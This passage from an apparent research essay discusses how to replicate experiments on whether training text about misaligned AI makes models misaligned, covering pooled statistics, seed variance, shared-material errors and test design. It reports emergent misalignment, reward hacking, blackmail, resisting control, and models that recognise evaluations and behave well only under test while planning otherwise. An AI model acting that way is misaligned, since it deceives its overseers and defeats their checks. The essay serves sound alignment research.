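Medical researchers have long known about this problem. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, call counting significant results "unacceptable". Studies too small to detect an effect get counted as evidence against it, as with the sunk-cost effect in the first Many Labs project. Requiring every run to be significant makes this worse. If each run has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, two runs will both detect it 64% of the time, and five runs will all detect it only 33% of the time. A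 laboratory that ran more seeds would therefore be more likely to call a real effect inconsistent. If the runs are pooled instead, extra seeds make the estimate more precise.

McKenzie and Brennan accept counting results by direction when better data are missing. Of the 23 differences that Schreiber and Goldstein report, 19 are positive. Two seeds of the same model are not independent, so it is fairer to count each model once. Counted this way, nine models lean towards harm, two lean the other way and one is exactly balanced. If there were no effect, a split that uneven would happen about 7% of the time.

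The pooled result is weak evidence that insecure code does some harm in most models, but the harm is often tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the average effect was 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Pooling suggests a large effect in one model, moderate effects in a few others, and little or none in the rest, so the "2 of 12" finding still doesn't amount to a universal effect.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct showed the strongest evidence of inconsistency. Insecure code appeared harmful with one seed and beneficial with the other, and the two results are about 2.8 standard errors apart. Noise in the test answers would rarely produce such a large gap in a single pair, but it would produce at least one among 11 pairs about 5% of the time. The difference may come from the training runs themselves. The two results average to zero, which hides this difference, so a pooled estimate needs to be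 reported with a measure of spread.

### Where the effect occurs

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models tended to show larger effects, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect across 13 models, including GPT-4o. The correlation depends heavily on a few very large models, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two models with the largest effects, or differences between model families, could explain it.

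The same 12 open models all became more misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, and the correlation with model size rose to 0.90. The medical result is harder to interpret because some of the test sentences were about human safety, which is close to what the training taught.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published a benchmark that separates such overlap from broader misbehaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). For each dataset, they left out test items from the same subject area. They measured how far each behaviour had moved towards its maximum:

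shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models with at least 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the benchmark had 70 billion, so this result doesn't contradict theirs.

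Even the extreme results may partly reflect the method. Ministral-3-14B lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its "misaligned" answers may have been plain mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method changed the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers, so another method might have affected it more. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so their narrow confidence intervals don't include variation between runs.

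The benchmark also shows that the original eight questions can miss changes as well as exaggerate them. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but discrimination on the new items had shifted by 0.18. Of the many pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

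The form of the training data helps explain why insecure code has a weak effect in many models. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. The advice versions produced more misalignment, and changing the format lowered the rate by 52.5% on average. They also found that the more closely a test question resembled the training data in the original model's internal activity, the more harmful the answers became after fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment spread more easily to the same kind of task in a new subject than to a new kind of task.

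Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task, so they conclude that stopping early avoids the problem. But this again relies on the significance rule, which can miss a real difference. To show that an early copy is safe, they would need a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a harmful effect.

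### A fast recovery that depended on answer length

Several researchers had reported that a little training on good examples quickly reverses emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this on one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice misaligned the model, as expected. Training on just 40 safe examples then sharply reduced the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice had little effect, so a little good data seemed to give lasting protection.

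The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Length may have mattered because longer answers give the model more text to learn from, so each safe example had more influence than each risky one.

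Realignment may still be a real effect. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that it reduced misalignment across many tasks, even when the corrective examples came from a different task than the harmful ones. Rao and colleagues undermined only the claim that recovery is almost immediate and lasts.

The team found this artefact by changing one feature of the data while keeping the meaning the same. More seeds or more laboratories using the same files would not have revealed it, because every run would have contained the same imbalance. Experiments on AI-portrayal text need similar checks. In Hu and colleagues' work on reward hacking, for instance, the set of documents saying Claude cheats was much larger than the set saying it never does.

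## How much do training runs vary, and what would pooling add?

In a psychology replication, each participant is one independent observation, and each laboratory contributes a group of participants who go through the same procedure in the same place. In a language-model experiment, the training run takes the place of the participant. Researchers assign each run to an arm, as psychologists assign each person to a condition, and each run produces one model. Each laboratory contributes a group of runs that share the same code, base model and post-training.

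Test questions are like the many small tasks that one participant completes. Adding more questions, or using the eight prompt formats that Tice and colleagues used, only makes the measurement of one model more precise. If runs in the same arm have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and a 4,000-question test has a standard error of 0.8 points, one model's score is typically about 4.1 points from its arm's average (√(4² + 0.8²)). An infinitely long test would only reduce this to 4.0 points.

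Nadaf similarly counts each prompt as one observation, however many answers the model gives, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. All the answers from one run also share that run's peculiarities, so a comparison of training methods has to count each run as one observation.

Two pretraining runs can produce different models even when they share a seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often billion-parameter models failed to refuse harmful requests and whether different models failed on the same prompts. The correlation was 0.985 between copies of one pretrained model that differed only in their post-training seed, and 0.814 between models pretrained from different seeds. Pretraining again from the same seed raised it only to 0.844, because tiny differences in how the chips calculate add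 up during training. Laboratories therefore can't recreate each other's models by agreeing on a seed, and each new pretraining run counts as a new observation.

### The error in a pooled estimate

A simple model of the results has three parts:

effect in laboratory l = μ + u_l + run error

Here μ (mu) is the average effect across all the laboratories that might run the experiment. The term u_l is the amount by which the true effect in laboratory l differs from that average, and its standard deviation is τ, as in the psychology projects. Run error is the chance variation between training runs. If runs in the same arm have a standard deviation of σ (sigma), the average of n runs has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between two arms has twice that variance. For L laboratories with n runs per arm, the standard error of the pooled effect is:

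SE = √(τ²/L + 2σ²/(Ln))

If σ is 4 points and τ is 3 points, for example, one laboratory with one run per arm has a standard error of √(9 + 32), or 6.4 points. Five laboratories with three runs per arm have a standard error of √(1.8 + 2.1), or 2.0 points. Because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread between laboratories, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of the usual two or so, which gives a margin of about 5.5 points. The 2.78 comes from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of laboratories. The table compares this design with others under the same assumptions.

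| Laboratories | Runs per arm in each | Total runs | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6.4 | Not measurable |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 3.3 | Not measurable |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 2.9 | ±8.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 30 | 2.0 | ±5.5 |
| 15 | 1 | 30 | 1.7 | ±3.5 |

Three of these designs use 30 runs, and the estimate becomes more precise as more laboratories share them. A single laboratory cannot get its standard error below 3 points, because extra runs shrink only the second term in the formula. It also can't measure how far its own effect lies from the average. Fifteen laboratories with one run each give the most precise average, but this design can't separate variation between laboratories from variation between runs. Three runs per arm make that possible but require more training runs.

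Tice and colleagues' smaller effects look even less certain once variation between laboratories is counted. If the assumed values are right, one run per arm in one laboratory gives a margin of about 12.5 points either way. The 6-point rise with negative text could then reflect anything from a 7-point fall to a 19-point rise in the average laboratory. The range around the 14-point drop from filtering would only just exclude zero, while the 36-point drop with positive text would still be at least 23 points. The gaps that filtering and late negative text left after post-training were all 10 points or less, so they would fall within the margin.

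If five laboratories found the same three effects, the intervals would be about 0.5 to 11.5 points, 8.5 to 19.5, and 30.5 to 41.5. The interval for the smallest effect would barely exclude zero. If the true average effect were 6 points, this design would detect it only about 60% of the time.

Five laboratories would also give a poor estimate of how much laboratories differ. The true standard deviation of their results could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. The first Many Labs project could estimate variation between sites much more precisely because it had 36 samples.

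### Variation on tests of ability

How useful this calculation is depends on σ, and most measurements of variation between runs come from tests of general ability. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters, about the same size as Tice and colleagues' models. On most of the tests, the standard deviation between runs was below 1 percentage point. It was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, and 2.2 points on COPA, which has 100. The ten runs had different starting weights but used the same data in the same order, so the figures may be lower than they would be if the data order had also varied.

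In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 25 collections of text, with three seeds each. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points for some collections.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in error during training. Models with similar accuracy also disagreed on many individual questions. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

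### Does this stability extend to misalignment?

Tice and colleagues cite PolyPythias as evidence that training is stable across seeds. But PolyPythias also found that gender bias scores varied widely between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the bias tests were unreliable, because they were short or had poor questions, and that the models differed less than the scores suggest.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) found a similar contrast in 25 versions of BERT, an earlier Google language model. On a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was steady at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation between the models' choices and the real gender balance of each occupation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed. The test covered only 60 occupations, so measurement error may explain some of the range, but the team also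 found that the seed itself made a large difference.

Chang and colleagues' results are less likely to be due to a poor test, because copies of the same pretrained model failed on almost exactly the same prompts. The test was therefore measuring something stable about each model. A single model's overall failure rate was typically 3.4 points away from the average for its training data. The averages for the 25 datasets had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the choice of run mattered about as much as the choice of data. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, as most experiments on AI-portrayal text do, they got the order wrong 23% of the time.

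The same set of models can be stable on one measure and unstable on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on an artificial language first helps models with 3 billion parameters. Across three seeds, the ordinary models' average ability score stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%. But the effect of the artificial language on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so it appeared slightly harmful with one seed and helpful with another.

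An effect on misalignment can also change direction. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned copies of a model saved at different points in a single pretraining run on insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, although scores on common ability tests were stable throughout pretraining. Two saved copies that had the same post-training also scored 53% and 21% on resistance to a trick that supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. The team had picked those two because they differed on other tests, so the gap is probably larger than usual. The study shows that a model's response to later training can change a lot while its ability scores stay stable, but it doesn't measure variation between seeds because all the copies came from one run.

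Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used 278 very small models to study variation between seeds. They pretrained the models on made-up statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between cities in the same region. The models had similar errors at the end of pretraining, and most learned the new task well, but their accuracy on angles between cities in different regions ranged from 7% to 50%. The pretraining seed usually mattered far more than the fine-tuning seed.

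Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30% accuracy on that harder test. If a laboratory trained three such models, there would be about an 85% chance that none of them reached 30%. If misalignment rates were as skewed as these accuracies, σ would be a poor summary of their variation, and a few runs could easily miss the rare cases. Models this small, trained on artificial data, are only weak evidence about language models with billions of parameters.

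Some findings suggest that larger models vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared how models trained from different seeds predicted the next word. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smallest models' never did. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model to answer in a certain style increased stereotyped answers by 1.2, 0.6 and 0.7 points with three different seeds. The spread is 0.6 points, as large as the smallest effect. These seeds changed only the later training, so the figures leave out variation from pretraining.

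Stability on ability tests is therefore weak evidence that misalignment rates are stable. Of these measurements, Chang and colleagues' 3.4 points is the closest to what a replication would need, and it makes the assumed σ of 4 reasonable. But their models were smaller than Tice and colleagues', and they measured refusals, so the true σ could easily be half or double that. Five laboratories with three runs per arm would have a margin of about 4 points if σ were 2 and about 9 points if it were 8. The 36-point effect would exceed the margin in either case, but the 6-point effect would fall within it if σ were 8.

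### Starting both arms from the same base model

Laboratories can remove some of the variation by training two copies of each base model, one in each arm. If a base model has a high misalignment rate, both copies inherit it, and much of it cancels out in the comparison. Chang and colleagues attribute 32% of the variation in failure rates to the pretraining run, 19% to the post-training seed, and the rest to the training data. On those figures, sharing a base model could remove up to about 60% of the variation between runs in the same arm.

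Sellam and colleagues used this design to test a remedy for gender bias. They trained each of their 25 models further on text with male and female pronouns swapped, then compared each model with its original version. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, a clear improvement even though the original models differed widely.

The design works well only with several base models. Tice and colleagues' late-stage models were all trained from one pretrained model, which may have been unusually easy to influence. Wen and colleagues' results suggest this is a real possibility, since the same fine-tuning had opposite effects on different copies. If five laboratories all downloaded that pretrained model, their 30 new training runs would still share a single base model.

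### Errors that every laboratory shares

Sharing documents or test questions causes the same problem. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers who tested many people on one short list of words and drew conclusions about words in general. Their statistics accounted for variation between people but not between words. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Adding participants could not correct it, because they all saw the same words.

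Suppose that five laboratories use the same documents about misaligned AI, and that these happen to have a stronger effect than most documents of their kind. Every laboratory's result will be too high by about the same amount, and so will the average. If γ (gamma) is the standard deviation of the effect across comparable sets of documents, the standard error for a claim about such documents in general is:

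SE = √(γ² + τ²/L + 2σ²/(Ln))

The first term isn't divided by L. With an assumed γ of 5 points, the standard error for five laboratories with three runs per arm is 5.4 points instead of 2.0. Ten laboratories would reduce it only to 5.2. The results might also agree closely, because an error that all the laboratories share doesn't show up as heterogeneity. A claim about only those particular documents doesn't need the extra term, so the smaller standard error is correct for it.

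Sellam and colleagues compared models trained on pronoun-swapped text throughout pretraining with models that received it only at the end. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from their own results and recalculating the difference. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, which treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest. It was 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.132 when they resampled both, so the apparently strong result depended on ignoring the uncertainty from the choice of occupations.

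Some of the error from a shared set of questions cancels out. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, separates maps that are hard for every agent from maps that suit some agents better than others. Similarly, a question that tends to draw misaligned answers from every model raises the misalignment rate in both arms and has little effect on the difference. An error remains if the added documents affect the chosen questions more than they would affect others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* gives a reason to expect this, because some prompts leave much more room for misbehaviour. A model can easily give harmful advice when asked an open question about a risky financial decision, but hardly when asked to summarise a passage of mathematics. Documents about misaligned AI would probably appear to have a larger effect on a test made up of such open questions.

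A shared judge can also distort the results. Chang and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each answer was a refusal, and it put the average failure rate at 53%. After the researchers checked a sample of its decisions, they lowered their estimate to 28%. More training runs could not have revealed this, because the same judge scored all 150 models. If the judge never missed a real failure, it must have misread about 35% of refusals as failures. Even if it did so equally in both arms, any difference between them would look about 35% smaller than it was.

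### What separate laboratories add

If laboratories shared everything, pooling their results would be the same as running more seeds in one place. New hardware alone seems to add little variation. When Chang and colleagues repeated another group's pretraining run on their own machines, the new model resembled the original about as closely as two of their own repeats resembled each other.

Separate laboratories are useful mainly because they make different choices. Even small differences can matter. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup caused surprisingly large variation in safety scores. OpenAI made larger changes when it trained a different base model on Tice and colleagues' documents and used different post-training. Running the original recipe with fifty more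 seeds would not have shown that the gaps could shrink so much under a different recipe.

Independent code also protects against mistakes. If a program accidentally trains on some documents twice or mislabels an answer, every run repeats the error, whatever its seed. A second laboratory that writes its own program is unlikely to make the same mistake. If the results differ, the two teams can compare their code and look for the cause.

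This variety increases τ, which makes the average less precise. But τ is also useful to a developer, who needs to know what would happen under its own recipe. With an average effect of 6 points and a τ of 3, about 95% of laboratories would have a true effect between 0 and 12 points. Some developers could then safely ignore the documents, while others would see about twice the average effect.

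## Which datasets and tests could every laboratory share?

Laboratories could start with the models, filtered training text, all 4,174 test questions and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues released. OpenAI later trained a different model on some of the documents and reused the questions, so other laboratories can work with these materials. But the collection lacks some of the experimental arms that a coordinated replication needs, and most of the questions are very close to the training documents.

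### What is already public

The synthetic documents come in two versions. In a draft posted in December 2025, Tice and colleagues described 558,897 documents, totaling about 1 billion tokens, and said they were available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Their February 2026 paper describes 14.9 million documents, which average about 740 tokens each instead of 1,800. Two commercial models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, generated the first version. For the second, the paper lists four openly available models in addition to those two.

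OpenAI probably used the smaller version, because its roughly 232,000 negative documents are close to the 230,000 OpenAI took from each side. The unfiltered model's reported misalignment rate on the Article questions also changed, from 41% in the draft to 45% in the paper. A laboratory that trained on one version and compared its results with those from the other could mistake a change in materials for a failed replication. The organisers should therefore give every file a version number and publish its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them.

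Filtering the training text left 453.5 billion unique tokens, and the team repeated some of them to get back to 500 billion. The filtered model therefore saw more repeated text as well as less text about AI, which confounds the comparison. Anyone who reruns it should repeat the same amount of text in the unfiltered arm.

Licensing could also cause trouble. The filtered text comes from other people's web pages, and commercial models wrote many of the synthetic documents. Companies that sell access to such models often forbid customers to train competing models on the output. The organisers should settle the terms for each file before any laboratory plans its work around it. If a laboratory can't accept the terms for some documents, openly available models could write replacements for all the laboratories to use.

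### Which arms the dataset needs

Every arm should receive the same number of added tokens, placed at the same point in training. A full set would have six arms.

| Added text | What the documents contain | Explanation it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Negative AI text | AI systems face a dilemma and misbehave | Portrayals of bad AI make a model behave worse |
| Positive AI text | AI systems face the same dilemma and behave well | Portrayals of good AI make a model behave better |
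| Neutral AI text | The same dilemma, with no sign of what the AI did | Any discussion of AI safety changes behaviour |
| Human misconduct | People face an equivalent dilemma and misbehave | Any story about wrongdoing makes a model behave worse |
| Human good conduct | People face an equivalent dilemma and behave well | Any moral example makes a model behave better |
| Unrelated text | Ordinary writing on other subjects | Extra training changes behaviour whatever the topic |

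The arm trained on unrelated text could help explain why both of OpenAI's document-trained models did at least as well on the chat tests as the model without document training. The documents may have made AI safety more salient, but they also gave each model 340 million extra tokens of training, and we don't know how much that contributed. Comparing models trained on neutral AI text with models trained on unrelated text would separate the two explanations.

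Neutral documents are hard to write. If a story stops just before the AI makes its choice, the model may fill in the ending it predicts. Writers could instead describe the dilemma and how engineers would investigate it. The organisers could then ask test readers to guess what the AI did, and keep the documents on which the guesses split evenly.

The human arms need a good and a bad version, because a single collection of moral dilemmas would mix the two. Take the question in which an AI can secretly make its successor loyal to its own values. In the human version, a departing manager could train a replacement to serve the company, or to protect the manager's own projects without the directors noticing. Researchers could then calculate:

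AI-specific effect = (negative AI − positive AI) − (human misconduct − human good conduct)

If negative and positive text about AI produced misalignment rates 30 percentage points apart, and the versions about humans produced rates 20 points apart, only 10 points would depend on the character being an AI. This comparison is also relevant to the dispute over Claude's blackmail, since critics said the model could have learned blackmail from stories about people. Some dilemmas, such as whether an AI should copy its own weights to an outside server, have no human equivalent, so the organisers would have to leave them out of both sets.

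The documents must also match in length, style and vocabulary. The earlier version had an average of 87 negative and 123 positive documents per question, and the later version nearly removed this imbalance, with 2,780 and 2,815. Genre is harder to check. OpenAI printed one example from each set: the positive one is a film pitch about an AI monitor called Astra, and the negative one is a news feature about a monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw. Two examples are too few to judge the whole collection, but if one set had more film pitches, genre could cause a difference in results between the arms. Researchers could look for such mismatches by deleting the sentences that reveal the AI's choice and training a simple classifier to guess each document's arm. If it guesses much better than chance, the arms differ in some other way too.

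### A second collection by different writers

A replication that uses only one collection of documents can support conclusions only about that collection, as Clark argued for lists of words. With the values assumed earlier, five laboratories with three runs per arm had a standard error of 5.4 points for a claim about such documents in general. Splitting the same runs evenly across two independent collections would reduce the standard error to about 4 points, and splitting them across five would reduce it to about 3.

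At least one separate collection already exists, a set of 5,000 AI-written novels that Aaron Silverbook of Hyperstition offered to other researchers. The novels retell older plots, each with a helpful AI companion and three random story devices added. About 2,000 of the plots came from AI summaries of popular public-domain fiction, and the rest came from a collection called WikiPlots.

These novels have the advantage of being unconnected to the test questions, but they have no negative counterpart, and most of their text isn't about the AI's decisions. A similar set that Tice and colleagues tested averaged about 170,000 tokens per story and had much less effect than their scenario documents. Writing a new collection with all six arms would make more sense. The new team should use different language models, make its own list of dilemmas and never see the test questions. The writing is cheap,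 since Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion tokens.

### When the test repeats the training documents

For each Article question, thousands of Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI in a similar situation and the choice it makes. The test then presents that situation, identifies the model as an AI and offers it the same choice. A base model that picks the misaligned option may just be accurately describing what AI systems do in its training data. The team acknowledged in their draft that the rates reflect "self-report" and not how a model would act in a realistic setting.

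The Textbook questions address part of this problem, because the team wrote no documents from them. Most of the effects persisted on these questions, which suggests that models had not just memorised answers to particular scenarios. Positive text throughout training lowered the misalignment rate by 36 points on the Article questions and 34 on the Textbook questions. Negative text at the end of training raised it by 29 and 28 points respectively. The effect of negative text throughout training disappeared on the Textbook questions, but it was small even on the Article questions.

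The two sets are still similar in other ways: Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both, and both offer two possible actions and cover familiar AI safety themes such as deception and resisting control. The wording of the options may also reveal the answer. In the examples Tice and colleagues printed, the misaligned option often ends with an excuse beginning with "since", while the aligned option often mentions a drawback with "even though". A model that had learned to prefer one style of sentence could score well on both sets without applying any lesson about AI.

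Researchers can easily test whether models are responding to the wording of the two options by showing them the options without the scenario. If the gap between arms hardly shrinks, the models probably are. Researchers could also rewrite the options so that the misaligned one mentions a drawback and the aligned one includes an excuse.

The questions do seem to measure something broader. Misalignment rates on them rose substantially after Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which had nothing to do with AI dilemmas. The questions can therefore detect misalignment that came from different training. But a change caused by the synthetic documents may be of a different kind, so a replication also needs tests that look less like those documents.

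### Four layers of tests

The evaluation suite could have four layers, each less like the training documents than the one before:

- **Trained-on scenarios.** The Article questions check whether a model learned what the documents said. If the rate doesn't change here, a null result on the other layers says little about the hypothesis.
- **New scenarios in the same format.** The Textbook questions belong here, with new ones by people or by other language models.
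- **Open chat.** The model writes its own answers, so it has no list of options to choose from.
- **Agentic tasks.** The model uses tools and has a chance to break rules while it works.

Laboratories should report a separate effect for each layer, because an average would hide how far the effect extends, which is the most useful information. For example, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used an AI to predict which training examples would make a model misaligned, then removed them from ordinary fine-tuning data such as UltraChat, a collection of conversations. Models trained on the remaining data were usually better aligned on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

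Some new scenarios should also be ones in which following the lesson of the positive documents would be wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that a model can learn good behaviour in one context and carry it over to another where it does harm. In many of Tice and colleagues' questions, the aligned choice is to report something to developers or supervisors. A model could learn to report everything, including a harmless secret that a patient told it in confidence, and still get a perfect alignment score on a suite in which reporting is always right.

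For the chat layer, laboratories could use some of OpenAI's tests. The blackmail scenario and some of the emergent misalignment questions came from earlier research by others. OpenAI's deception test is more realistic but much harder to share, because OpenAI built it from real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Other laboratories could instead send their models to OpenAI, which would run the test and return the scores.

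Some agentic tasks don't need a judge. With OpenAI's impossible coding problems, for example, a program can detect cheating by checking whether the model passed. But Tice and colleagues' models are too small for long tasks with tools, and a model that can't code won't cheat at coding either. Each task should therefore have a version that can be solved without cheating, and a laboratory should report the agentic result only if its models can complete that version. Laboratories with small models would run the other three layers.

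### Prompts and judges

A small change in the prompt can matter as much as a change in the training data. Tice and colleagues also gave the Article questions to Llama 2, an older model from Meta. Its misalignment rate was 44% when the prompt contained only instructions for answering, 30% when the prompt also said that the model was an AI assistant, and 19% when it described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. Every laboratory should use the same set of prompts and publish the results for each prompt.

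The change in a model's misalignment rate between prompts can be informative. Telling Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant raised its misalignment rate after post-training from 35% to 41% on the Article questions and from 29% to 39% on the Textbook questions. The filtered model's rate rose by only about 1 percentage point on each. We would expect this pattern if ordinary web text had taught the unfiltered model that AI systems behave badly. The evidence is weak because each arm had only one training run, but it is easy to follow up because the test compares a model with itself. A replication could ask every question without assigning the model a character, after telling it that it is an AI assistant, and after telling it that it is a human employee.

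Scoring open chat requires a judge model. If a company hosts the judge, it can update or withdraw it, and later laboratories could end up using a different one. The organisers should choose a model with downloadable weights, keep a copy, and fix its instructions and the threshold for a misaligned answer. People should also check the judge by labelling a random sample of answers from every arm, without knowing which arm each answer came from. If the judge makes more mistakes in one arm, for example because the added documents gave those models an unusual style, the arms can appear to differ when they don't.

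### Keeping the tests out of training data

Once a test is public, developers may collect it along with other web text and accidentally train on it. As with most benchmarks, models could then memorise the answers. Sharing the training documents for these experiments adds another problem, because the documents are text about AI. A future base model trained on web data that includes 15 million synthetic stories about good and bad AI would no longer be a clean baseline.

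The main pretraining data for Tice and colleagues' models came from a web collection published in 2024, before anyone had written the questions, so it doesn't contain them. Newer base models might have been trained on them. The organisers could use only models whose training data ends before December 2025, or search the training data for exact sentences from the shared files. They could also put a unique string of characters in every file, so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data.

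Access controls also help. The dataset *Emergent Misalignment Organisms*, which contains 6,000 examples for each of four kinds of harmful advice, requires users to request access. According to its description, the datasets it builds on are password-protected to deter automatic collection. For the strongest protection, an organisation that trains no models could keep some new questions private until every laboratory had finished training. It could publish a checksum of the questions beforehand to prove that nobody had changed them after seeing the models.

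### Models that suspect a test

More capable models often notice that they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. Researchers who looked for open statements of suspicion would therefore have missed nearly all of it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able to deceive and to recognise tests may appear harmless in an evaluation and behave differently after release.

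The training documents in this experiment could teach models to recognise tests. In one of Tice and colleagues' questions, the model is told that it is probably in a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. The misaligned option is to behave helpfully because of that suspicion, while planning to act differently in real use. If this question has the average number of documents, nearly 2,800 negative ones describe an AI that does this. A model that learned this behaviour would score better on a recognisable test, which might partly explain why negative documents sometimes improved the scores of OpenAI's models.

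To check whether models hide misbehaviour when they suspect a test, researchers could write each agentic task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic names, files and mistakes. If negative text raises misbehaviour only in the realistic version, the models are probably hiding it in the other. Researchers could also ask the model at the end of each task whether the situation was real, then compare the answers between arms. Some models won't answer honestly, but a large difference between arms would still suggest that the documents had changed something besides the models' willingness to misbehave.

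### One suite or several?

If each laboratory ran its own tests, nobody could tell whether conflicting results came from the models or the tests. But flaws in a shared suite would produce the same errors in every laboratory, and those errors would look like replicated findings. AI developers and governments have already tried versions of both approaches.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. This wasn't a replication, since the companies did not use a common protocol. National AI safety institutes have worked more like a Many Labs project. Starting in 2024, members of their international network jointly tested the same models and compared methods, at first with question-and-answer tests and later in multiple languages and on agentic tasks. These projects show that competing companies and separate governments can share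 tests, but they don't show how to coordinate training, because they all tested finished models.

Some practical support is also in place. AISI agreed in May 2026 to work with its Australian counterpart on good evaluation practice. In June it began to release more of its own testing software, building on Inspect, its open toolkit for running evaluations. If every laboratory ran the same evaluation code, small differences in how they read or score an answer would not be mistaken for differences between models.

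A replication could combine the two approaches by giving every laboratory the same core questions, plus its own random selection from a much larger pool written by several teams. With the values assumed earlier, cutting a test from 4,000 questions to 1,000 raises the typical error in one model's score only from 4.1 points to 4.3, so each laboratory could use 1,000 questions for the core and 3,000 for its own selection. If an effect appeared on the core but not on the other questions, the core would be the likely cause, and the laboratories could find that out without training another model.

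## What should be agreed before anyone trains a model?

Laboratories that share documents and tests can still reach different conclusions if they analyse their results differently. Tice and colleagues' published figures offer 30 ways to test whether text about misaligned AI makes a model worse. Each compares a model trained with this negative text to the unfiltered model. The comparisons differ in which of two question sets was used, at which of three stages the text was added, and whether the model was tested before post-training or under one of four prompts after it. Negative text raised the misalignment rate in 22 comparisons, by up to 29 points, and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 21 points.

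Tice and colleagues reported all of these figures, so readers can see the conflict. But a team that chose one comparison after seeing the results could support almost any conclusion. A coordinated project would have even more comparisons to choose from, so its members should agree on which ones count before seeing any results.

### A model protocol

The table gives a protocol for testing one claim, that adding text about misaligned AI during midtraining makes a model more misaligned after post-training. The numbers are only examples.

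| Item | Rule | Choice it closes off |
|---|---|---|
| Primary contrast | Misalignment rate with negative AI text minus the rate with neutral AI text, after post-training | Comparing against whichever arm gives the largest gap |
| Primary test | All the new two-option scenarios, with the "AI assistant" prompt | Reporting a favourable subset of questions or prompts |
| Checkpoint | The final saved copy, after a fixed number of steps | Picking the copy with the most convenient score |
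| Number of runs | Three per arm in each laboratory, with seeds fixed in advance | Adding runs until the result looks significant |
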